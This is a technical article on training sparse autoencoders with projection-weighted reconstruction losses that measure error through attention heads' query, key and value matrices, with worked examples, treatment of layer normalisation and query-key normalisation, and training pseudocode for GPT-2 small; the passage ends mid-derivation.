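# Projection-weighted reconstruction losses: training sparse autoencoders on what attention heads read from the residual stream

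## What an attention head reads and what a sparse autoencoder is trained to keep

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, hoping to break them into parts a person can interpret. It describes each activation vector with a few directions from a large learned set, then rebuilds the vector from those directions. The rebuilt vector is almost never an exact copy, so training tries to make the difference between the two small. This difference is usually measured by its squared length, called the squared error.

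A projection-weighted reconstruction loss changes how a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is measured. It is used in research on attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. A head reads its input through three matrices, which amplify some directions of the input and discard others. The weighted loss applies these matrices to the error before measuring it, so an error counts in proportion to the change it makes inside the head.

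### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and layers influence one another through what they add to it.

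Much of the research on attention heads uses GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions.

The computation in one head starts with layer normalisation, which centres the stream vector and brings it to a standard length, with some learned rescaling. Call the result $x_i$ for position $i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a query matrix, a key matrix and a value matrix, each with 64 rows and 768 columns:

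$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

Each product also gets a constant bias, which cancels in any comparison between two inputs. For a query at position $i$ and a key at the same or an earlier position $j$, the attention score is the scaled dot product

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}$$

The softmax function exponentiates the scores of position $i$ and divides each by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. These weights $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. The head averages the value vectors with them, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the 64-dimensional average back to 768 dimensions, where it joins the stream:

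$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the last token, a few heads called name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name and copy it towards the output. The queries and keys determine where such a head attends, and the values determine what it copies.

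$W_Q$ has 64 rows and the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so $W_Q$ sends at least 704 independent directions to zero. The same is true of $W_K$ and $W_V$. Even if the three matrices read entirely different directions, the head depends on at most 192 dimensions of its input. At least 576 independent directions are therefore unread, meaning that they don't affect the head's queries, keys or values. A whole layer can still read the entire stream, because its twelve query matrices have 768 rows in total.

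A single attention score often depends on only a few of the 64 dimensions that a projection keeps. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) studied GPT-2 small's heads on sentences like the one about Mary. They split each score into 64 terms, one for each matched pair of a query-side and a key-side direction (the singular vectors of the combined query-key matrix). They then removed, as noise, the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less. Usually 20 terms or fewer remained, and often only two or three. This rule keeps only the large positive terms, so the count probably understates how many directions have some influence. The directions that mattered also changed with the input, which is a problem for any scheme that fixes its weights in advance.

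In many newer models, the query and key maps rotate with position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the score therefore depends on positional information that the stream does not contain. GPT-2 small has no such rotation and adds position to the stream at the start.

### The sparse autoencoder

The 768 coordinates of the stream mean little individually. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders work from the hypothesis that a model represents many concepts as directions, that it has more of these directions than dimensions, and that only a few are active on any given token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this hypothesis and the counterexamples to it. If the hypothesis is roughly right, it should be possible to learn the directions from a large sample of activations.

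In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the autoencoder consists of two lines:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The first line is the encoder, which computes one activation for each dictionary entry and uses the ReLU function to replace negative values with zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ by its activation and adds up the results. These columns are the dictionary, and a column together with its activation is a feature. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with as many as 131,072 features on GPT-2 small, or about 170 for each dimension of the residual stream. They first centred each activation vector and scaled it to unit length, which brings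 it close to what a head receives after layer normalisation.

With so many directions available, accurate reconstruction is easy unless something limits how many the autoencoder may use at once. The natural measure is L0, the average number of features active on a token. Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly, because the count stays constant under almost every small change and so has a gradient of zero. The classic substitute is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations:

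$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Trainers usually hold the decoder columns at unit length, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column to compensate, without making the features any sparser. Even with this constraint, the L1 penalty pulls all activations towards zero, including those of features that are clearly present.

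Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty with TopK, an encoder that keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Choosing $k$ sets L0 directly, so the training loss keeps only its first term, squared error. The encoder therefore learns which $k$ features best describe a token from squared error alone.

The reconstruction error is $e = x - \hat{x}$, and mean squared error is the average of $\lVert e \rVert_2^2$ over many tokens. Some authors also divide by the number of dimensions, which changes only the scale. Gao and colleagues report a normalised version, which divides the average by the error of always predicting the mean activation.

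### Why squared error became the default

Much of the current recipe comes from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), who studied the multilayer perceptron in a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They chose an autoencoder over older dictionary learning methods partly because it could handle 8 billion training vectors. They also worried that stronger methods might recover features the model itself cannot access.

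One argument for squared error starts from cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, which scores the probabilities a model gives to the next token. In a simple example, a single neuron can only be on or off, and four mutually exclusive situations each have a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in one situation, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires in two of them indiscriminately, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Cross-entropy therefore favors a neuron with two unrelated meanings, which the autoencoder is meant to separate, whereas squared error need not have this bias.

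Bricken and colleagues saw a further benefit in training a dictionary only on activations. They acknowledged that such a dictionary might capture patterns in the text that play no part in the network's computation. But because training did not use the features' effects on the model's output, those effects could serve as an independent check. They checked selected features this way and found, for example, that suppressing a feature for Arabic script made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Including a head's own matrices in the loss makes this check less independent.

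Squared error has remained the default reconstruction loss since then. A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues gives squared error plus L1 as the canonical objective, and the main variants it compares differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes training a separate autoencoder on each head's query vectors, also with squared error and an L1 penalty. Training on queries removes whatever $W_Q$ erases, but the loss still weights every direction in query space equally, whether or not any key ever points along it.

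### Equal errors, unequal effects

Squared error takes into account only the length of a reconstruction error, but the effect of a head's matrices on that error also depends on its direction. The loss seems neutral for the residual stream because rotation doesn't change an error's squared length, and the stream itself has no privileged axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behavior.

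When the reconstruction takes the place of the original input, the head's query changes by

$$W_Q x - W_Q \hat{x} = W_Q e$$

and its key and value change in the same way. Because the decoder is a sum, the reconstructed part of the query is a sum too. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) sets this out feature by feature: multiplied by a head's matrices, each dictionary direction has a query vector and a key vector of its own. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, rewrite the attention and output of GPT-2 small's heads in such terms and drop the error from the formulas. How much they lose by dropping it depends on $W_Q e$, $W_K e$ and $W_V e$, and ordinary training controls none of these directly.

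An example with invented numbers shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose one reconstruction of the normalised input has an error of length 3 in an unread direction. Its squared error is 9, but the head's query does not change. Another reconstruction has an error of length 0.5 in a direction that $W_Q$ stretches fourfold. Its squared error is 0.25, one thirty-sixth of the first, but the query moves by 2. If a key of length 8 lies along that shift, its score changes by $2 \times 8 / 8 = 2$, and its attention weight relative to a position with an unchanged score changes by a factor of about 7.4. Layer normalisation reduces the contrast a little, because an error made before that step, even in an unread direction, changes the vector's length and so rescales the rest of the vector.

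Squared error is a decent guide to how much an autoencoder damages the predictions of the model as a whole. Gao and colleagues found that at a fixed L0, squared error and this damage fell together along a clean power law as they made their dictionaries larger. But at the same L0 and the same squared error, TopK autoencoders did less damage than other kinds, so errors of equal size were not equally harmful. When the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder replaced GPT-4's own activations, the damage was still large enough that GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

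These figures describe whole models. The clearest measurements of single heads come from *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting attention heads and applies it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. *HeadVis* compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

Luger and colleagues studied a head that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option. They passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that were close to it after projection. The closest ones also marked some piece of content as the relevant one, but in contexts broader than multiple choice. These features are nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, but the key projection maps them close together.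 They found the same pattern on the query side. They examined only a handful of examples, and not every head behaves this way. In an early-layer head that links the two halves of a split year such as 1776, the features closest to a year feature after projection were all about years.

If an autoencoder replaces one such feature with another, and the two are perpendicular and of unit length, the squared error is 2. Leaving the feature out gives an error of 1, so plain squared error penalizes the swap more. But the swap barely changes this head's keys, whereas the omission could keep the head from attending to the correct answer.

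The second head shows the opposite danger. It was tested on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, though one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. To find out why, Luger and colleagues computed vectors for many countries and cities and subtracted each group's average. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a mean cosine of +0.17. The head's projections reversed this, giving a mean cosine of −0.47 between the country's query and those cities' keys. For the keys of cities elsewhere, the mean was +0.01.

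As a rough calculation, suppose the vectors for a country and one of its cities share a single component and are otherwise unrelated. A cosine of 0.17 then implies that this component makes up about 17% of each vector's squared length, so a dictionary could lose it and still account for the other 83%. If the head's matrices respond mainly to that component, losing it would remove most of what lets the head tell a domestic city from a foreign one. Luger and colleagues isolated this mechanism with artificial prompts and say it explains only part of what the head does with places in ordinary text, so the example shows that such a case exists but not how common it is.

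Anyone who wants to build a head's view of the stream into the loss faces a series of choices:

1. Which matrices should the error pass through? A dictionary fitted to $W_K$ alone may lose the information that $W_V$ copies.
2. Is the projected error enough, or should the loss follow it further, to the scores and the head's output? A shift in a query does nothing if no key points along it, and a shift in a value does nothing if no position attends to it.
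3. Should training target the attention pattern itself? Softmax ignores any change that raises all of a position's scores equally, so the pattern can stay the same while the scores move.
4. Do the weights have to come from the head at all? Whitening takes them from the statistics of the activations, and other losses take them from the effect of an error on later layers.
5. How should the loss divide its weight among heads and layers? GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a direction that one of them erases may be essential to another.
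6. What would count as evidence of better features, once the loss has already used the head's matrices and a low projected error is no longer a surprise?
7. Is the gain worth what the dictionary loses for other purposes, given that an ordinary dictionary already allows QK attribution, the splitting of an attention score into contributions from pairs of features?

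## Measuring reconstruction error through the query, key and value matrices

When a reconstruction with error $e$ replaces a head's input, the head's query, key and value change by $W_Q e$, $W_K e$ and $W_V e$. The simplest projection-weighted loss adds up the squared lengths of these three changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{proj}} = \alpha_Q \lVert W_Q e \rVert^2 + \alpha_K \lVert W_K e \rVert^2 + \alpha_V \lVert W_V e \rVert^2$$

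The constants $\alpha_Q$, $\alpha_K$ and $\alpha_V$ are nonnegative weights. Someone who only wants to explain where a head attends can set $\alpha_V$ to zero, but also explaining what the head copies requires all three terms.

### From three terms to one matrix

The squared length of a vector is its dot product with itself, so $\lVert W_Q e \rVert^2 = (W_Q e)^\top (W_Q e) = e^\top W_Q^\top W_Q e$. The key and value terms expand in the same way, and the loss becomes

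$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{proj}} = e^\top M e, \qquad M = \alpha_Q W_Q^\top W_Q + \alpha_K W_K^\top W_K + \alpha_V W_V^\top W_V$$

For GPT-2 small, the metric matrix $M$ is a symmetric $768 \times 768$ matrix. The error $e^\top M e$ is never negative because it is a sum of squares. Setting $M = I$ gives plain squared error.

The eigenvectors of $M$ show what the loss charges for. A symmetric matrix of this size has 768 perpendicular unit eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_{768}$, with eigenvalues $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{768}$, and

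$$e^\top M e = \sum_{i} \mu_i \, (u_i \cdot e)^2$$

Each eigenvalue is the cost of one unit of squared error along its eigenvector. Plain squared error sets all these costs to 1.

For a single head, most of the eigenvalues of $M$ are zero. Multiplying each of the three matrices by the square root of its weight and stacking the results gives a matrix $R$ with 192 rows, such that $M = R^\top R$. The rank of $M$ therefore cannot exceed 192, so at least 576 of its eigenvalues are zero. Errors along those eigenvectors add nothing to the loss, however large they are.

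A large eigenvalue means that the head amplifies a direction, but that direction contributes little to the head's queries, keys and values if the activations barely vary along it. The variance it contributes is the eigenvalue times the variance of the activations along it. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports a related result for single heads in Pythia-160M, a small open model. During training, a few of a head's singular vectors often come to account for most of its relative attention, and a test with randomly rotated singular vectors showed that a few large singular values do not explain this. The eigenvectors of $M$ are even harder to interpret as features, because they mix three maps in proportions that the $\alpha$ weights determine.

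Losses of the form $e^\top M e$ already exist with other choices of $M$. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each coordinate of the error by its own weight before squaring, which makes $M$ diagonal. They set the weights from variances, which they use as a rough guide to which dimensions carry a single concept. They tested the loss on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, with 32 active features per token. One language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict where else the feature would be active. The stronger of two weightings raised the accuracy of these predictions in every layer, by 3.8 percentage points on average, while the weaker one lowered it slightly in two layers.

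This is decent evidence that changing the metric changes which features an autoencoder learns. It isn't evidence about attention heads, because their matrices do not enter the loss. A head's $M$ also has off-diagonal entries, so errors in different coordinates can add up or cancel.

### A two-coordinate example

Suppose the input is $x = (10, 1)$ and the key map is $(0.1, 3)$, so the true key is a single number, $0.1 \times 10 + 3 \times 1 = 4$. Suppose also that the autoencoder may use only one feature, which copies either the first or the second coordinate exactly.

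| Coordinate kept | Reconstruction | Error | Squared error | Rebuilt key | Squared key error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (10, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Second | (0, 1) | (10, 0) | 100 | 3 | 1 |

The first coordinate contributes 100 times as much as the second to squared error, but only a ninth as much to key error. The first coordinate is larger, but the key matrix gives it little weight, so the second supplies three quarters of the key.

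The metric matrix for this example is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has rank one, with eigenvalue 9.01 along the direction $(0.1, 3)$ and zero along $(30, -1)$. An error of $(30, -1)$ changes the key by $3 - 3 = 0$, even though both coordinates are wrong.

A trained encoder does not have to copy coordinates at their true values, and this creates a problem. For a single feature with direction $d$, the activation that minimises the weighted error is

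$$z = \frac{d^\top M x}{d^\top M d}$$

For the second coordinate this gives $12/9$, about 1.33, and for the first it gives $0.4/0.01 = 40$. Both reconstructions, $(0, 1.33)$ and $(40, 0)$, produce a key of exactly 4, so key error alone no longer distinguishes them, although their squared errors are about 100 and 901.

A real key has 64 numbers, so one activation can rarely cancel every part of an error. But the loss still doesn't constrain the 576 unread directions, so the autoencoder's reconstruction can take any value along them.

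The formula for $z$ also gives a way to initialize the encoder. Under plain squared error, the best activation for a single feature comes from projecting the input onto $d$, so people often initialize the encoder as a copy of the decoder. Under the weighted loss, the corresponding initialization is $M d$.

### The ridge term

The usual repair for a matrix with zero eigenvalues is to add a small multiple of the identity:

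$$e^\top (M + \varepsilon I)\, e = e^\top M e + \varepsilon \lVert e \rVert^2$$

A unit error in any direction now adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the loss. In the example, the loss is $9 + \varepsilon$ if the first coordinate is kept at its true value and $1 + 100\varepsilon$ if the second is. Keeping the second gives the lower loss until $\varepsilon$ reaches $8/99$, about 0.08. If the encoder can choose its activations freely, the switch happens at the same value, and any positive $\varepsilon$ below it breaks the tie in favor of the second coordinate.

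The ridge term also trains the part of the decoder that the head does not read. Without it, the gradient of $e^\top M e$ with respect to the reconstruction is $-2Me$, which lies within the 192 dimensions or fewer that the head reads. The reconstruction loss therefore does not train the unread part of a decoder column. In a randomly initialised column, that part holds about 75% of the squared length, since 576 of the 768 dimensions are unread. The untrained part does not affect the head, but it makes the column a poor description of anything in the residual stream. For example, the column's cosine similarity with a feature from another dictionary would mostly reflect noise.

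The ridge can also make the autoencoder use some of its $k$ active features to describe directions the head ignores, because activations may vary a lot in those directions and even a small $\varepsilon$ penalizes losing that variance. With a large enough $\varepsilon$, training gives the ordinary autoencoder again, so it makes sense to train with several values and record both kinds of error for each.

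### Putting the terms on one scale

Queries, keys and values can differ greatly in size. Suppose a head's queries have a total variance of 400, its keys 100 and its values 4. With all three $\alpha$ weights at 1, losing 1% of the query variance adds 4 to the loss, as much as losing all of the value variance.

Dividing each term by its own variance fixes this:

$$\alpha_Q = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_Q (x - \bar{x}) \rVert^2}$$

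Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, and $\alpha_K$ and $\alpha_V$ follow the same formula. A sample of activations is enough to compute these constants before training. The ridge can have the same form, $\varepsilon = \rho / \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2$. With $\rho = 0.1$, losing all the variance of the input adds as much to the loss as losing 10% of the query variance.

Each term is now close to the fraction of variance that the reconstruction fails to explain. The match is not exact because the usual definition of explained variance, given in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), uses the variance of the error, while the loss uses the mean squared error. A constant offset in every reconstruction adds to the loss but does not change the variance of the error.

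The three fractions are worth reporting separately. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites the attention weights of GPT-2 small as sparse units and reports a single combined error for queries, keys and values, which is below 4% in every layer. In the invented head above, a reconstruction could lose the values completely and still have a combined error of only $4/504$, or 0.8%. The paper also compares the rebuilt attention pattern with the original, which can reveal some errors in the queries and keys but none in the values.

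Weighting the fractions equally is still a convention, since it counts 1% of the query variance the same as 1% of the value variance, regardless of how much each contributes to the head's output. Scaling does keep the loss the same when someone doubles $W_Q$ and halves $W_K$, which has no effect on attention, but other ways of refactoring the two matrices still change the loss.

### Layer normalisation

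A head reads the residual stream after layer normalisation, so the loss has to include that step. Let $r$ be the raw stream vector, $\bar{r}$ the mean of its coordinates and $\sigma(r)$ their standard deviation. The head's input is

$$x = g \odot n + b, \qquad n = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{\sigma(r)}$$

where $g$ is a learned gain for each coordinate, $b$ is a learned bias and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

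Since $W_Q x = (W_Q\, \mathrm{diag}(g))\, n + W_Q b$, one can fold the gain into the matrix and work with $n$, while the bias cancels in the error. *Further Comments*, a set of notes for the interpretability library TransformerLens, works through this algebra. An autoencoder trained on $n$ needs the folded matrices, because with the original matrices the loss would give a coordinate with a gain of 0.5 four times its proper weight.

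Subtracting the mean also prevents every head from reading the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Removing this component from the folded matrices doesn't change the model's output, and it ensures that errors in this direction add nothing to the loss. Many newer models instead use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Their heads can read the all-equal direction, so centring should be turned off when folding RMSNorm, according to the documentation page TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*.

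The division by $\sigma(r)$ is harder, because no fixed matrix can reproduce it. When the reconstruction $\hat{r}$ replaces $r$, there are two ways to compute the query error:

$$\text{frozen: } \; W_Q\, \frac{(r - \bar{r}) - (\hat{r} - \bar{\hat{r}})}{\sigma(r)} \qquad\qquad \text{recomputed: } \; W_Q \left( \frac{r - \bar{r}}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{\hat{r} - \bar{\hat{r}}}{\sigma(\hat{r})} \right)$$

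Here $W_Q$ includes the gain. The frozen version keeps the original vector's scale, and the recomputed version uses the reconstruction's scale, as the model would.

Recomputing the scale hides errors in the reconstruction's overall length. If $\hat{r} = 0.8\,r$, the two normalised vectors are identical and the recomputed error is zero. With a frozen scale, the error is 20% of the query, ignoring biases. This matters because the L1 penalty tends to shrink activations, and a loss with a recomputed scale would not penalise the whole reconstruction for shrinking in proportion. For small errors, recomputing removes the component of the error along $n$ and leaves the rest roughly unchanged, so the metric depends on the token.

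If the autoencoder works with $n$, freezing the scale gives a single $M$ for all tokens. It also keeps the computation linear, so the contributions of the active features and the decoder's constant term add up exactly to the rebuilt query. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* instead normalises each dictionary direction separately. The paper lists this among the choices that readers may question, since the model normalises the whole vector at once.

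For training, the frozen scale seems the better default. The recomputed scale is better suited to tests that put the reconstruction back into the model, because it shows what the head would receive. A loss with a recomputed scale can still penalise errors in length if the ridge term uses the error before rescaling. *Further Comments* says that treating the scale as a constant is usually safe, but less so for a circuit that makes up a large part of the stream's length. An autoencoder that reconstructs the whole vector can change that length considerably.

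One can also avoid the choice by using a model without layer normalisation. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* includes code for loading such a version of GPT-2. The features would then describe the fine-tuned model, which may differ from the original.

### Rotary encoding and normalised queries and keys

In models with rotary position encoding, each position rotates its query and key before the dot product. The encoding splits the vector into pairs of coordinates and turns each pair by an angle that depends on the position. A rotation preserves length, as *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) proves for the full encoding. If $P_m$ is the rotation at position $m$, then

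$$\lVert P_m W_Q e \rVert = \lVert W_Q e \rVert$$

The query and key terms are therefore the same at every position, and $M$ needs no adjustment. This also holds if the model rotates only some of the pairs. In the full-attention layers of Google's Gemma 4, for example, 25% of the pairs rotate, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026). But rotation changes the angle between a query error and a given key, so a loss that measures errors in the attention scores has to include the rotation.

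Query-key normalisation has a larger effect. It brings each query and key to a standard length before the dot product, which stops attention scores from growing out of control during training. OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, two families of open models, both use it. The common form applies RMSNorm to the projected vector:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\gamma \odot q}{S(q)}$$

In this formula, $S(q)$ is the root mean square of the query's coordinates, with a small constant for stability, and $\gamma$ is another learned gain. *QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) saves memory by using the fact that $\gamma$ can be merged into a fixed matrix but $S(q)$ cannot. The same split works for a reconstruction loss, with $\gamma$ folded into $W_Q$ before any rotation and $S(q)$ either frozen or recomputed for each token. Freezing $S(q)$ multiplies the query term by $1/S(q)^2$, so the metric still varies between tokens.

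Suppose a query has length 8 and its error has length 2 in the same direction. The error changes every score of that query by 25% without query-key normalisation, and by almost nothing with it. An error of the same length at right angles to the query turns the query by about 14 degrees with or without normalisation, before the gain is applied.

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, measured how much key lengths matter. They swapped key lengths between tokens at the same position in different texts and left the key directions unchanged. This raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.188 in a standard model with 190 million parameters, but by only 0.00012 in a matching model with query-key normalisation. Errors in key length are therefore worth penalising in the standard model. In the normalised model, a loss on the raw keys would make the autoencoder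 use features to reconstruct lengths that hardly affect the model's output.

Implementations also differ in how many heads share a scale. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes a headwise form, with one scale per head, from a layerwise form, with one scale for all the heads in a layer. Under the layerwise form, a head's query can still be longer or shorter than those of the other heads, so its length carries information. An error in one head's query also changes the scale for all the others, and a loss computed on a single head would not measure that effect.

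The value term is simpler in most models because values have no normalisation of their own. Gemma 4 is an exception. Its implementation in MaxText, a library of language model code, normalises values as well as queries and keys, so all three terms require a choice of scale.

### Sparsity and decoder norms

The sparsity penalty has no fixed meaning until we define the length of a feature. Ordinary autoencoders settle this by holding every decoder column at unit length. With a weighted loss, length has two reasonable definitions.

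If each column $d$ has ordinary unit length, $\lVert d \rVert = 1$, an activation measures how much a feature adds to the normalised input. The L1 penalty for a given effect on the head then depends on how strongly the head amplifies the feature. To produce an effect of size $c$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$, the activation must be $c / \sqrt{\mu}$, so a feature along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9 has a third of the penalty of one with eigenvalue 1 for the same effect. The penalty therefore pushes columns towards strongly amplified directions, whether or not the data contain a feature there.

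One can instead require $d^\top (M + \varepsilon I)\, d = 1$. Activations then measure the effect on the head, plus a small contribution from the ridge, and equal effects incur equal penalties. Without the ridge, a column in a direction the head does not read would have length zero and could not be rescaled to length one. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* guards against a similar failure by dividing each column by its ordinary length or by a small constant, whichever is larger.

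TopK has no penalty but still needs a convention for column length, because length affects whether a column's activation ranks among the $k$ largest. An encoder can learn to compensate, but it may not do so fully.

Multiplying $M$ by 100 has the same effect on training as dividing the L1 coefficient by 100, apart from the overall scale of the loss, so a coefficient tuned for squared error cannot carry over to the weighted loss. Comparisons should use equal L0, which does not depend on the scale of the activations.

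### Three designs that look alike

There are three ways to use a head's matrices to train a dictionary. They differ in what the encoder takes as input and what the decoder reconstructs, though descriptions of them can sound almost the same.

| Design | Encoder reads | Decoder rebuilds | Features are directions in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream SAE with weighted error | the head's input | the same input | the residual stream |
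| SAE on queries, keys or values | one of these vectors | the same vector | the head's query, key or value space |
| Transcoder | the head's input | its query, key or value | the residual stream for the encoder, the head's space for the decoder |

A residual-stream SAE trained with weighted error keeps its dictionary in 768 dimensions, so we can multiply the same feature by $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, or by another head's matrices. We can also compare it with features from ordinary dictionaries, though how meaningful the comparison is depends on the ridge.

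An SAE trained on one head's queries, keys or values works in 64 dimensions, and its features have no unique counterpart in the residual stream. If $c$ is a direction in query space, the stream vectors $d$ that satisfy $W_Q d = c$ can differ by any vector in the null space of $W_Q$, which has at least 704 dimensions. The pseudoinverse of $W_Q$ gives the shortest of these vectors, but the model may use a different one.

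In *S3-Attention*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a TopK autoencoder of this kind on keys and then apply it to queries too. They use it to search long documents, treating a passage as relevant if its keys activate the same features as the question's queries. A hybrid version scored 24.87 on a set of long-document tasks with Llama-3-8B, compared with 25.01 when the same model read the full text. This is a good result for retrieval, but it is weak evidence of how well the features describe attention, because the hybrid also uses ordinary word matching and always keeps the beginning and end of the document. The search also counts only the features that a query and a key share, whereas an attention score includes the dot products between different features.

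Friedman and colleagues train autoencoders on the outputs of individual heads. This differs from the other approaches because each output is already an average of values from many positions.

A transcoder is a network that reads one activation and rebuilds another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the common kind, which reads the input of a multilayer perceptron and rebuilds its output. A transcoder for an attention head would read the residual stream and rebuild the query, key or value. Each feature would then have a direction in the stream that determines when it activates and a direction in the head's space that determines what it contributes. The sparse units in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* have a similar form. Each reads from the stream and adds one fixed vector to the queries and another to the keys, so an attention score becomes a sum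 over pairs of units.

A weighted residual-stream SAE needs the ridge to be an autoencoder of the stream; without it, the SAE is closer to a transcoder. Its loss is then $\lVert R x - R \hat{x} \rVert^2$, which depends only on the stacked queries, keys and values. If $R$ has its full rank of 192, every vector in the 192-dimensional space of stacked queries, keys and values equals $R d$ for some stream direction $d$. The weighted SAE can therefore produce exactly the same rebuilt queries, keys and values as a transcoder that predicts all three with one set of features.

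In both designs, the encoder also takes the whole stream as input, including the unread directions, so it could activate a feature because of information the head never receives. The rebuilt query might then be accurate because the encoder used that information. Restricting the encoder's weights to the directions that $R$ reads prevents this.

### A training step

The following pseudocode trains a residual-stream SAE using weighted reconstruction error for one head in GPT-2 small. It uses a TopK activation, a frozen normalisation scale and decoder columns with unit Euclidean length.

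```
# once, before training
fold the gain g into W_Q, W_K, W_V and remove their all-equal component
a_Q, a_K, a_V = 1 / total variance of W_Q n, W_K n, W_V n on a sample
eps = rho / total variance of n on the same sample
R = stack(sqrt(a_Q) W_Q, sqrt(a_K) W_K, sqrt(a_V) W_V)    # 192 x 768, fixed

# at each step, for a batch of stream vectors r
n     = (r - mean(r)) / sigma(r)
z     = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (n - b_pre) + b_enc), k)
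n_hat = W_dec z + b_pre
e     = n - n_hat
loss  = batch average of ( |R e|^2 + eps |e|^2 )
update W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_pre by gradient descent
rescale each column of W_dec to unit length
```

Using a recomputed scale means centring `n_hat` and dividing it by its own standard deviation before computing the term with `R`, while leaving the ridge term as it is. Multiplying a reconstruction by `sigma(r)` and then adding `mean(r)` puts it back into the stream.

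The code never forms $M$. Multiplying the error by $R$ takes about 147,000 multiplications per token, compared with 590,000 for $M$. The encoder of a dictionary with 32,768 features takes about 25 million, so the weighting adds very little computation to training.

Learning may still be slow in some directions, because the gradient is small wherever only the ridge applies. The part of each column that the heads don't read therefore tends to converge last. The query, key and value errors can level off while $\lVert e \rVert^2$ is still falling, which is a reason to log the terms separately.

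Two quick tests catch most mistakes in the setup. The first adds a vector from the null space of $R$ to a reconstruction, which should change only the ridge term. The second subtracts from $\hat{n}$ the mean of its coordinates, computes $g \odot \hat{n} + b$ with the centred $\hat{n}$, and feeds the result into the model's original query matrix in place of the head's normalised input. The true query minus the resulting query should equal the $W_Q e$ that the training code computes. If they differ, the most likely cause is a gain folded in twice or not at all.

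## Weighting errors by their effect on attention scores and head outputs

An attention score depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, and a loss with separate query and key terms can give a different result for each pair. Take any invertible $64 \times 64$ matrix $A$ and make the replacements

$$W_Q \to A W_Q, \qquad W_K \to A^{-\top} W_K$$

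The dot product of a query and a key is then

$$(A W_Q x_i)^\top (A^{-\top} W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top A^\top A^{-\top} W_K x_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$$

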